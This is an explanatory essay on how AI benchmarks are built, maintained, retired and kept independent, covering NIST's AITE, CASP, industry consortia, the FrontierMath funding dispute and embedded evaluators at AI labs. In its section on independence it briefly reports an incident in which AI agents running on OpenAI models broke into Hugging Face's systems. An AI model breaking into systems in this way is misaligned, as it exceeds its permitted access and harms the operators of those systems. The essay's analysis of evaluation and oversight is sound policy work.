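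Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam, to illustrate the validity problem. The exam bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the questions has the same easy numbers, so a model's high score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger ones.

All 445 papers had passed peer review, so about 374 earned publication at a leading conference without reporting how uncertain their comparisons were. This is stronger evidence than the citation study that the usual rewards don't depend on careful measurement, although the figures are approximate. Second reviewers checked 46 papers, and their agreement with the first averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether a paper presents evidence of validity takes judgement, so the 53.4% figure is probably less reliable than the count of statistical tests.

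There is no good evidence yet that published ratings have changed how people make benchmarks. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement in code quality during 2023 and 2024, but their data end in November 2024, the month BetterBench came out. Bean and colleagues' review also includes no papers from after 2024. Repeating that review with papers from 2026 could show whether the 16.0% has risen.

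Conference rules have had a more visible effect. When NeurIPS required basic Croissant metadata in 2025, most accepted papers supplied it, but hardly any used an optional extension that covers biases, sensitive content and how the data was collected. The requirement may not explain the whole difference, because filling in the extension takes more thought than naming a licence. For 2026 NeurIPS asked for the extension too, and Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on dataset submissions without it. Authors can ignore a rating on a website without consequence, but that would change if a conference or funder demanded a minimum score.

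### Prizes and grants

Prize money can attract people who have no use for a conference paper. Humanity's Last Exam divided its $500,000 prize pool into $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes for individual hard questions drew specialists who would never have built a whole benchmark.

They also made it easier for faulty questions to get in. To enter the test, a question had to defeat several leading models, and a question with a wrong answer key does that easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models solve 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to 34% of the test. Expert reviewers can remove some of them afterwards, but this takes more time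 than it would for an ordinary exam. This hypothetical example doesn't prove that the filter caused the errors FutureHouse later reported in about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers, but it shows how a prize for difficulty can produce an error rate that high even when most contributors are careful.

The filter also distorts comparisons. It removes the questions that the chosen models could answer at the time, so those models start with artificially low scores. A later model with different strengths and weaknesses can look better without being more capable.

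Other prizes reward the design of a whole benchmark. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety with support from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, offered $250,000 in prizes, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000, for benchmarks that help measure or reduce risks from AI. Judges can assess whether a benchmark's tasks fit its stated purpose, which nobody can tell from a single question. But they see the benchmark when it is new, before users have found its faults, and winners get their money whether or not they later correct those faults. An organiser could hold back part of each prize for a year and pay it once the winner had dealt with the errors users reported.

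Grants can pay for later upkeep if the funder plans for it. OpenAI paid for the original problems in FrontierMath, and the corrections came more than a year later. TREC, by contrast, cost its sponsors and users roughly $1.6 million a year on average, including upkeep. Its staff replaced worn-out material as part of their job, so the work didn't depend on anyone needing another publication.

### Reputation as payment

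Some newer proposals try to reward contributors with recognition. PeerBench, an open-source prototype from 2025, has separate leaderboards for the people who write tests, the people who review them and the models that take them. Writers gain reputation when reviewers rate their tests highly, and better tests carry more weight in the models' scores. Participants put up collateral, which they can lose for bad behaviour. Reviewers see a small random sample of the live tests in private, and everyone can inspect a test after it is retired.

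This rewards quality more directly than citations do, and it gives people a reason to keep supplying new tests. The difficulty is that a reviewer's ratings count for more when they agree with the consensus. If four generalists approve a chemistry question and one specialist sees that the answer is wrong, the specialist loses standing despite being right. Reviewers who care about their reputation will learn to guess what the others think. PeerBench could reduce the problem by revising reviewers' standing after a test is retired and outsiders have checked it, but that would work only if outsiders bothered to check old tests, which again takes unpaid expert time.

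Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) are building LatamBoard, a public collection of benchmarks for Latin America, and want universities, companies and professional bodies to contribute tests in return for visibility. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, they argue that money alone won't produce enough regional benchmarks, because writing one takes knowledge of the subject, machine learning, statistics and software operations, and hardly anyone has all four. For example, a Mexican physician may know exactly how a system should read a local health record but be unable to turn that knowledge into a working test.

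If that is right, software that handles the technical work might bring in more experts than a larger prize would. The argument is weaker on upkeep. Daniel and colleagues describe a benchmark as something people build once and then use indefinitely, but models learn test items and answer keys need correcting. They acknowledge that it remains unclear who will maintain the tests and who will pay for the computing. A company may gain publicity on the day it donates a benchmark, but it has little reason to assign staff to it three years later.

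### Correction and retirement

Sometimes the best thing a maintainer can do is tell people to stop using a test. San Joaquin and colleagues call this *deprecation*. Full deprecation means that nobody should use the benchmark to evaluate current or future models, while partial deprecation keeps the sound parts and repairs or removes the rest. They list seven grounds for it:

| Ground | What has gone wrong |
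|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the maximum and no longer reveal further gains |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the test items |
| Statistical bias | An unbalanced test rewards a shortcut, such as calling every sample normal when nearly all of them are |
| Annotation errors | Too many of the answers are wrong |
| Obsolete task | The task no longer matters, such as unscrambling letters in a test of reasoning |
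| Invalidated assumptions | Real use has changed; finding one fact in a long text is a poor stand-in for combining several |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning |

Maintainers can often partly repair a benchmark that has contamination or statistical bias, for example by removing leaked items or rebalancing the sample. A benchmark with an obsolete task or a broken assumption usually needs to be retired completely. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, in which past decisions guide later ones. This makes sense for tests with different purposes, but two people could accept every criterion in the table and still disagree about whether an error rate of 6% is too high.

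The procedure has three steps. Somebody first assesses the benchmark, using performance trends, published criticism and user comments. They then publish a report that describes the problem, any alternative benchmark and how to interpret old scores. Finally, they notify users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared. Each corrected version needs its own identifier, since a score of 70% may mean different things on the old and new versions. If a developer doesn't say which version it used, readers should go by the date of the test.

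Retiring a benchmark is easier than retiring training data because developers can run a replacement on an existing model without retraining it. San Joaquin and colleagues also advise benchmark makers to plan for retirement when they create a benchmark, name a contact, and archive the material so that later researchers can study it.

The people best placed to carry this out often have reasons not to. A developer whose model leads a ranking may lose a favourable claim, and a benchmark's makers may want to protect their reputation and the software they have built around it. OpenAI is a partial exception because it advised others to abandon SWE-bench Verified, which it had assembled itself, but by then models had little room left to improve their scores on it. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes retire a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence of what one would do while a flawed test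 still made its newest model look good.

San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want outside bodies to be able to act, especially when a test's makers have abandoned it. Their main example is the European Union's AI Office, which has duties under the EU's AI Act concerning the evaluation of powerful general-purpose models. It could publish lists of benchmarks that are unsuitable for assessing particular risks, such as help with biological weapons, and require companies that sell models in the EU to update their documentation. Benchmark makers could appeal to independent experts. A regulator that relies on test results has an interest in removing bad tests, but it would need enough specialists to judge them and answer appeals.

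Competitors may also want a benchmark retired. A developer near the bottom of a ranking gains if users stop trusting it, and a team with a new benchmark gains if users abandon the old one. Both may do useful work in finding errors, but they would also benefit from retiring a test that still works. A deprecation report therefore needs evidence detailed enough for someone with no stake in the outcome to check.

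## Which institutions can keep a benchmark

Keeping a good benchmark takes years of work, unlike declaring one unfit, which takes a single decision. A custodian's choices also affect which companies look best, so anyone who relies on a score has reason to ask who made those choices, who could have reversed them, and who paid for the benchmark.

### The five jobs of custody

A custodian chooses what the benchmark tests and how to score the answers, holds the hidden items, runs the tests, corrects errors and publishes the results. Each of these jobs gives whoever does it some power over the ranking.

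That power is easiest to see in the choice of a scoring rule. Suppose two AI systems look for emergencies in 3,000 images, 300 of which show one. System A misses 30 emergencies and raises 270 false alarms, while System B misses 60 and raises 54. If the custodian treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a false alarm, A gets 30 × 10 + 270 = 570 penalty points and B gets 60 × 10 + 54 = 654, so A wins. If a miss is only five times as bad, A gets 420 and B gets 354, so B wins.

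The other jobs matter too. Whoever holds the hidden items could leak them, and whoever runs the tests chooses the harness. Whoever corrects errors decides which complaints to investigate first, and the publisher can delay a result that would embarrass a sponsor. Different organisations can do these jobs, as they do for some of the best-run tests.

Five kinds of organisation keep benchmarks today:

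| Kind of keeper | Who pays | Who can overrule it | What happens if money or staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | The programme can end with one budget, though the agency and its archives usually survive |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | The members, by vote | Other members can carry on, but the test loses value if large competitors quit |
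| Scientific community | Research grants, plus unpaid work by scientists | The funder, by not renewing a grant | Volunteers can keep a round going, but not indefinitely |
| Non-profit | Donors, foundations and clients | Its board, and a client within the terms of a contract | Nobody may be able to use the hidden items unless another body takes them over |
| Company | Customers and investors | Its owners | The owners can close, sell or change the test |

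### Public agencies

NIST, which scored DARPA's contests, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. According to the road map from NIST (2026), organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, so outsiders propose much of what AITE tests. Developers can submit models, which NIST runs in a closed environment so that the developers don't see the test items. NIST also holds the data and publishes the scores. Taking part is voluntary.

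By joining, the data owner learns how well leading models do its own task without building a testing system, and the developer can compare its model with others on data that none of them could have trained on. The owner must trust NIST with its data, and the developer must trust NIST with its model. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

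In the first three tests, models interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on public safety events. The safety test uses a detection cost function, which weights misses against false alarms as in the example above. NIST plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score, which few benchmark papers do. With 10,000 genome trials, an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between models would be unlikely to be due to chance.

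It is too early to say whether AITE will work. It launched with results from one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST lists only as "Example Model 1", and the evaluation period was due to begin in August. DARPA could bring strong teams into its contests because it also controlled their grants. AITE offers developers information and publicity instead, and a company that expects a poor result can stay away. Because the programme has so few tests, NIST warns against assuming that models will do similarly well on new data and tasks. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

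TREC is NIST's best-documented success, but its collections fell far behind the scale of commercial search engines, a common weakness of public programmes.

Public institutions that keep benchmarks also answer to politicians. When NIST compared American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the American models came out ahead across 19 benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST, posted the results and thanked the president for his AI policy. The scores may be accurate, but a Chinese company or official would have an obvious reason to doubt them, and scores can't serve as a reference point unless both rivals accept them.

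European Union law gives public measurement bodies a role in developing benchmarks, though a vague one. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its second paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" in cooperation with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Metrology is the science of measurement, and many countries have a national institute for it.

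The wording helps with the first job of custody and leaves the other four unassigned. Legislators named no custodian, set no budget and did not say who should hold hidden test items or settle disputes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of performance and only asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring it, although *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says the Act requires benchmarking of these systems. The article does not apply until 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

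The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act, compares this work to legal metrology, the rules that keep shop scales and meters accurate. An inspector can check a petrol pump by filling a can of known volume, because everyone agrees what a litre is. Nobody has an equivalent for "robustness", and researchers first have to agree on what the word should mean. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attempts to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research. Article 84 of the Act, reprinted by DATUREX as *Union AI testing support structures*, also requires the Commission to designate bodies that can give independent technical advice on AI. One of these bodies could become a custodian if the Commission decided to make it one.

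### Industry consortia

Computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when companies advertised speeds from tests they had adapted to their own machines. In 1988, rival firms formed two bodies to keep common tests. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) covers processors and other parts of computer systems, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) covers databases.

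SPEC and the TPC both depend on *run rules*, the written conditions under which a company may publish a score. The rules specify, for example, which software settings the company may use and what it must disclose so that others can repeat the run. For its main benchmarks, the TPC also requires an independent auditor to check each result before publication. At SPEC, committees of member companies review submissions.

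Companies still found gaps in the rules. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a database feature mainly to raise its score on a TPC test. According to Kim Shanley's *History and Overview of the TPC* (1998), Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. The TPC then banned such "benchmark specials". SPEC went further in 2024, when it marked more than 2,600 published results for Intel processors as non-compliant because Intel's compiler (the software that turns code into machine instructions) had used advance knowledge of one test program. Intel is one of SPEC's most important members, so the decision is good evidence that a consortium can overrule a powerful company. But the results were already public, and buyers may have relied on them.

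MLCommons, founded in 2020, applies the same approach to AI. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. The training benchmarks time how long a system takes to bring a model to a set level of quality. In the "closed" division, every entrant uses an equivalent model, so differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that runs it. The "open" division allows more changes. Entrants submit their code and logs, and their competitors review them before MLCommons publishes the results. MLCommons also keeps a safety benchmark.

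Peer review by competitors works well for speed tests because rivals understand each other's tricks and gain from exposing them. It would be harder to use for tests of language models' abilities, because checking for contamination would require access to the training data, which developers guard much more closely than the code for a speed test. Members might also all prefer a test that makes the whole industry look good, and their customers don't usually get a vote.

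### CASP and the scientific communities

Every two years since 1994, CASP has tested how well researchers can predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Laboratories tell the organisers about unpublished structures that they have determined by experiment or soon will. The organisers post the sequences, and research groups send in predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. One of the main measures runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match and a score in the 20s or 30s means the prediction looks nothing like the real protein.

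CASP largely avoids the high cost of writing hard test items because its answers come from research that somebody has already paid for. Chen notes in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that determining a single structure can take years. CASP has collected 1,300 targets this way in sixteen rounds. In return, it invites the laboratories that supply them to co-author papers in a special journal issue, which gives careful suppliers credit that scientists value.

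CASP also divides the work of keeping the benchmark among several groups. The experimenters supply the answers and must keep them confidential until the predictions are in. University researchers organise the rounds, and separate teams of assessors judge the results. Assessors can't compete in the parts they judge, and participants are told not to contact them directly. Assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also apply the old ones, so readers can see whether a ranking changed because the prediction methods improved or because the scoring changed.

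This arrangement let researchers trust even surprising results. Scores on the main measure had mostly stayed between the 30s and 50s until 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored in the 90s. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen that the contests also exposed "duds" that researchers would otherwise have pursued for years. The 2024 round and a follow-up contest contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA, because the new methods were usually no better than classical ones.

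CASP's weak point is its funding, since a test that helped produce Nobel-winning work depended on a single funder's renewal decision. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a copy of a US grant record, shows an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and an end date of 31 May 2025. Two years at that rate would pay for one round, at about $1.3 million excluding the cost of the experiments. The organisers' overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych (2025), *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, credits that one grant.

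CASP's seventeenth round went ahead anyway, and by June 2026 the Protein Structure Prediction Center had counted 186 groups and 25,945 submissions. Its website still named the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which had paid for the old grant, as sponsor. The institute may have provided new money, or perhaps nobody had updated the page. Organisers who had run CASP for decades and scientists who work on it alongside their normal jobs probably helped it survive the grant's end date.

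Finding targets is also getting harder. CASP now wants structures that AlphaFold 3, a later version of DeepMind's system, predicts badly, and tells laboratories that the others are probably too easy. Like the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, this rule puts one system and those closely related to it at a disadvantage. It is less likely than that filter to fill the test with wrong answers, because CASP's answers come from experiments rather than a question writer's opinion. A poor experimental structure could still get through.

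Other fields could copy the method where new answers regularly become available, as with unpublished experiments or future events. The method is less useful for testing whether a model can write a good legal brief, because no experiment will later show which brief is correct.

### Non-profits and companies

A non-profit can start a benchmark faster than a government can, and it doesn't need its competitors' consent. Epoch AI created FrontierMath this way, but it needed OpenAI's money to commission the problems. It later published its own errors even though this damaged a well-known product, but finding them had taken more than a year. A small organisation can also lose much of its knowledge of a test when one or two people leave.

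Companies keep several of the rankings that buyers consult. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. Artificial Analysis runs existing benchmarks itself and combines the scores into an index. Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro and publishes leaderboards, and it also sells training data to AI developers. AI developers write tests too, as OpenAI did with GDPval.

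A company that earns money from testing can pay for staff and computing that a university group lacks. Few academic teams could have afforded OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example. But the company may lose interest in work that others depend on. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that measures how readily language models produce hateful or abusive text, relies on Google's Perspective API to score the answers. Branford and Kraft note that this service is about to end. After that, nobody will be able to score new models exactly as earlier researchers scored old ones, even though the test questions are still available. A custodian therefore has to maintain the scoring software as well as the questions.

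### One keeper or several

A few institutions already seem to have much of the influence over AI benchmarks. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine learning researchers used in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, and found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, looked at language models in particular. They took 134 public benchmarks and gave each an "authority" score:

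a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 · log(1 + stars)

The stars are bookmarks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers then divided each benchmark's authority equally among its authors' institutions. By this measure, the top institution held about 31% of all authority and the top three held almost half. By comparison, the most productive AI developer had made about 17% of the models in the sample.

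These figures need caution because the 31% share is inconsistent with the concentration index of 0.042 that Cebrian and colleagues also report for institutions. Such an index usually adds up the squares of all the shares, so an institution with 31% would contribute 0.31² = 0.096 on its own, more than twice the reported total. With an index of 0.042, the largest share could be at most about 20%, not far above the 17% for models. Cebrian and colleagues also used an AI model to infer where authors worked, and did not merge different names for the same institution. Their broad finding of concentration agrees with the 2021 study, but the claim that tests are much more concentrated than models is not secure.

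Writing a benchmark is also different from keeping it. This calculation credits a university if one of its researchers co-wrote a popular test, even if nobody there has looked at it since.

To find out what causes concentration, Cebrian and colleagues ran a simulation. At each step, a new evaluator either creates a benchmark, with probability γ, or picks an existing one. The chance of picking benchmark i is proportional to

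A^α · exp(−β · O)

where A is the benchmark's authority so far, O measures how much people have overused it, and β is how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests. They set α at 1.5, so a test with ten times the authority of another is about 32 times as likely to attract the next user, before any penalty for overuse. When almost no new benchmarks appeared, one test took over regardless of the penalty. Even a small flow of new tests greatly reduced concentration, while a larger penalty made little difference.

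This suggests that funders who want more variety should pay for new tests instead of criticising old ones, but the evidence is weak. Concentration fell when γ was about 1 in 10,000, which creates only one new test on average in a run of 10,000 steps, so the result probably depends heavily on how the simulation began. Real benchmarks have appeared quickly since 2021, but Cebrian and colleagues found no statistically clear fall in concentration.

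A single keeper can spread the cost of security, computing and expert staff over many tests, and everyone knows where to find the result. A single ranking also makes it harder for developers to pick whichever result flatters them. Suppose two equally good models take ten independent tests and each has an even chance of winning each one. The probability that both win at least one is 1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.8%, so both developers can nearly always advertise a victory, whereas only one could after a single test.

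A single keeper's mistakes, however, affect everyone. If it chooses the wrong task, the whole field may work towards the wrong goal, and if it loses its budget, there is no substitute. It may also miss what matters to people unlike its staff. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a test and still know little about Nigeria. But ten keepers from similar institutions might all leave out the same things, so the number of keepers matters less than how different they are.

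Some of this conflict disappears if different organisations do different jobs. Many groups could write tests while one body maintained an agreed list of them, set the conditions for running them and published all the results together. Agreeing on the list beforehand would prevent developers from choosing which scores to report, and a fault in one test would do less damage because the results would include other tests.

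In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that keeps the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, published *Benchmarks Matter*, which recommends a US government benchmarking hub, either within NIST or at another agency. The hub would coordinate testing across the government, maintain a set of important benchmarks and write regular reports for policymakers. It would work with outside organisations rather than build everything itself, in partnerships modelled on the way the US government funds AI research.

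The plan would give specialist groups steadier support and still give officials one place to look. But the ARC Prize Foundation had an interest in recommending it, because it is the kind of organisation that would receive such support. The proposal also leaves open who could overrule the hub if it chose a bad test. It presents benchmarks partly as a way to secure American leadership in AI, so the hub might serve US agencies well but struggle to gain acceptance in China.

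AITE, launched the following year, does some of the same work by accepting outside tests and publishing the scores in one place. It has no comparable duty to coordinate the government's testing or advise policymakers.

### Whether developers should keep the tests

Fifty researchers who use machine learning to simulate atoms and molecules published a plan for their field, *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026). One of its principles for good benchmarks is that "the benchmark maintainers and the model developers should not be the same group".

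A developer that keeps a test can favour its own model without inventing results. It can choose tasks that suit the model, look for errors mainly among the questions the model got wrong, or publish when the ranking looks best. Developers can also favour their models when they run the tests themselves. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company had used different models for different benchmarks when it reported results for its Llama 4 family.

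The main objection to excluding developers is that they often know the most about what a test should measure. CASP, for example, used to have a category for general methods of estimating how accurate a predicted protein structure was. The organisers dropped the category for single proteins because the people who built the models consistently gave more reliable estimates. Excluding developers entirely would have meant losing those estimates.

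Behler and colleagues' plan shows how hard a complete separation would be. Its authors include staff of Meta and Microsoft Research, and many of the others build models too. They list the Fairchem leaderboard, which comes from Meta's chemistry team, among the established platforms. Their rule is somewhat more persuasive because it would restrict some of its authors, but the plan also suggests that the field can't yet do without tests kept by developers.

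Under one proposal, the winner of a blind contest would organise the next one but could not compete in it. The organiser would understand the problem well without judging its own system, and the job would pass from group to group. But the contest would leave out what may be the best system, so its top score could understate what the field can do. A company might also skip a contest if winning meant sitting out the next one. And even without competing, the organiser could still choose problems that its rivals find difficult.

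CASP's rule is less drastic because it applies to each part of the contest separately, so a researcher who judges RNA predictions can still compete on proteins. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who helped create AlphaFold, has sat on CASP's advisory board, where he can suggest what the contest should test without scoring entries. The computing consortia give developers a much larger role but require them to carry it out in front of their competitors.

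Both approaches let developers help write the tests and the rules, but prevent any one developer from having sole control over the hidden answers or the scoring in a contest its own system has entered. A large laboratory could accept that restriction and still have its experts advise on the benchmark, but it would have to let someone else publish the score when its model did badly.

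## What it means for a benchmark keeper to be independent

An outside body that publishes a developer's bad score may still rely on that developer for income or permission to use its models. People tend to call it independent simply because it is a separate organisation. The same goes for *third-party evaluators*, which test a developer's models or check the developer's own tests.

### Four kinds of independence

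A keeper has independence of *money* if its income doesn't depend on which results it reports. It has independence of *access* if the developer can't see the hidden test items and the evaluator can use the models and records it needs without the developer choosing what to show. It has independence of *publication* if it can release an unfavourable finding without the developer's approval. It has independence of *staff* if the people who make the judgements have no personal stake, such as shares in the developer or hopes of a job there.

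An organisation can have one of these without the others. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses a large amount of free computing credit from these companies. In August 2026, it and Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported on an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR took no payment for this work, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

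It still depended on OpenAI for the evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a planned two-day visit that became three visits totaling six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also say their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected what they wrote and redacted.

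By contrast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the companies it tests to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as any other grants or investments from those companies. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules protect staff independence fairly well and prevent a company from cutting the fee for a report it dislikes, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time.

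### FrontierMath and OpenAI

The best-documented dispute over a benchmark's independence concerns FrontierMath, for which OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had the contributing mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them up in shared online editors. Many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying, and some outsiders assumed that only Epoch AI would have the questions and answers.

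Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark, compared with the scores below 2% that Epoch AI had reported for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini (Fortune, 2025). A new version of the FrontierMath paper appeared the same day and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

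In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, complaining that contributors had been unable to make an informed choice about who would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access to the data until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it had not seen a separate hold-out set.

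Other statements from Epoch AI complicated that account. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but, according to The Decoder, said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a hold-out set it was still developing. Epoch AI later explained that this set would contain 50 of the 300 problems and was not yet final. OpenAI would own those 50 too and would receive the questions but not the solutions. The contract had required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly announcing OpenAI's role, but had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring them. Epoch AI told only some of them, so it was partly responsible for the silence.

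The verbal promise not to train on the problems did not rule out using them to choose between models, as several commenters on the post pointed out. A developer that holds the answers can test many versions of a model and continue with whichever does best. Suppose it has ten versions that would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and it tries each on 250 problems. Each score has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the ten errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 4 points too high by luck alone. Over many rounds of development, the same feedback can also tailor a model to the test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check this.

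The 50-problem hold-out set could expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a 4-point boost. At a score of 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is 6.1 points, and a model would have to score about 13 points lower on them than on the other 250 before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could also read the 50 questions and could have paid mathematicians to solve them, though that would take deliberate effort, whereas a company can train on leaked answers by accident.

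Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce both publicly. It kept the right to test any developer's model and publish the result. In 2026 it also announced that many of the problems were faulty, and a stricter contract might have made that harder. But OpenAI still owned the questions, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore practise on the test, while its rivals had to compete on it without access to the questions. By the time of the apology, OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set.

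Some critics on LessWrong said they objected only to the concealment, not to the money or even the access. Concealment does particular damage to a score that rivals are meant to accept. People who compared o3's 25% with the 2% of other models thought they knew the test conditions, but they didn't know about the access, the condition that most favoured o3.

### What developers want from outsiders

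In a 2025 report on its members' view of third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described three things outsiders can do for a developer. They can *confirm* its work by repeating its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from the results. They can test the *robustness* of its conclusions with methods of their own choosing. Or they can *supplement* its staff, as when a biologist helps design a test of whether a model could assist in making a weapon.

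These jobs need different amounts of independence. The biologist needs hardly any, because the developer is buying expertise and nobody else relies on the biologist's verdict. Someone who repeats a borderline safety test needs nearly the same model and the exact prompts used in the original test, and must be free to announce that the result didn't hold up. A developer that calls all three jobs "external testing" gets credit for independence that the biologist didn't have.

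The Frontier Model Forum's report treats independence mainly as freedom of method and judgement. It mentions funding only in a closing list of work still to do. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they may look, and assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is partly a safety precaution, since an assessor may be handling a model with its safeguards removed, and a leak could be dangerous. But an assessor often can't know which information is necessary before seeing it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had to notice for themselves that the transcripts had gaps.

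Advocates of *frontier AI auditing* want something closer to a financial audit, in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims against set standards. One scheme would grade audits on four levels, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so readers could tell how thorough an audit was. But an auditor with deep access may still depend on the company for its fee, which the grade would not show.

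### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Amodei said these *embedded evaluators* should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

Evaluators had already begun to organise. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, hosted the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum in San Diego. Its *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard for independent evaluations at the event. This was apparently AEF-1, which METR (2025) describes as covering the "independence, access, and transparency" of third-party evaluations. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who used to run the US government's centre for AI standards, chairs the forum. In September evaluators also published a letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that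 set out minimum conditions for embedded work. It called for evaluators to have control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because evaluators embedded at one company might carry trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. The companies were also considering a ban on evaluators working inside two laboratories at once. That would protect secrets, but it would make a small evaluator more dependent on one company and prevent it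 from comparing the two laboratories.

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote on its blog that in the long term it would prefer funding from "pooled or government sources". OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms, which show how finely publication rights can be divided.

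Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can keep evidence out of the reports but can't easily hide that it did. It can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but it can't ask for cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

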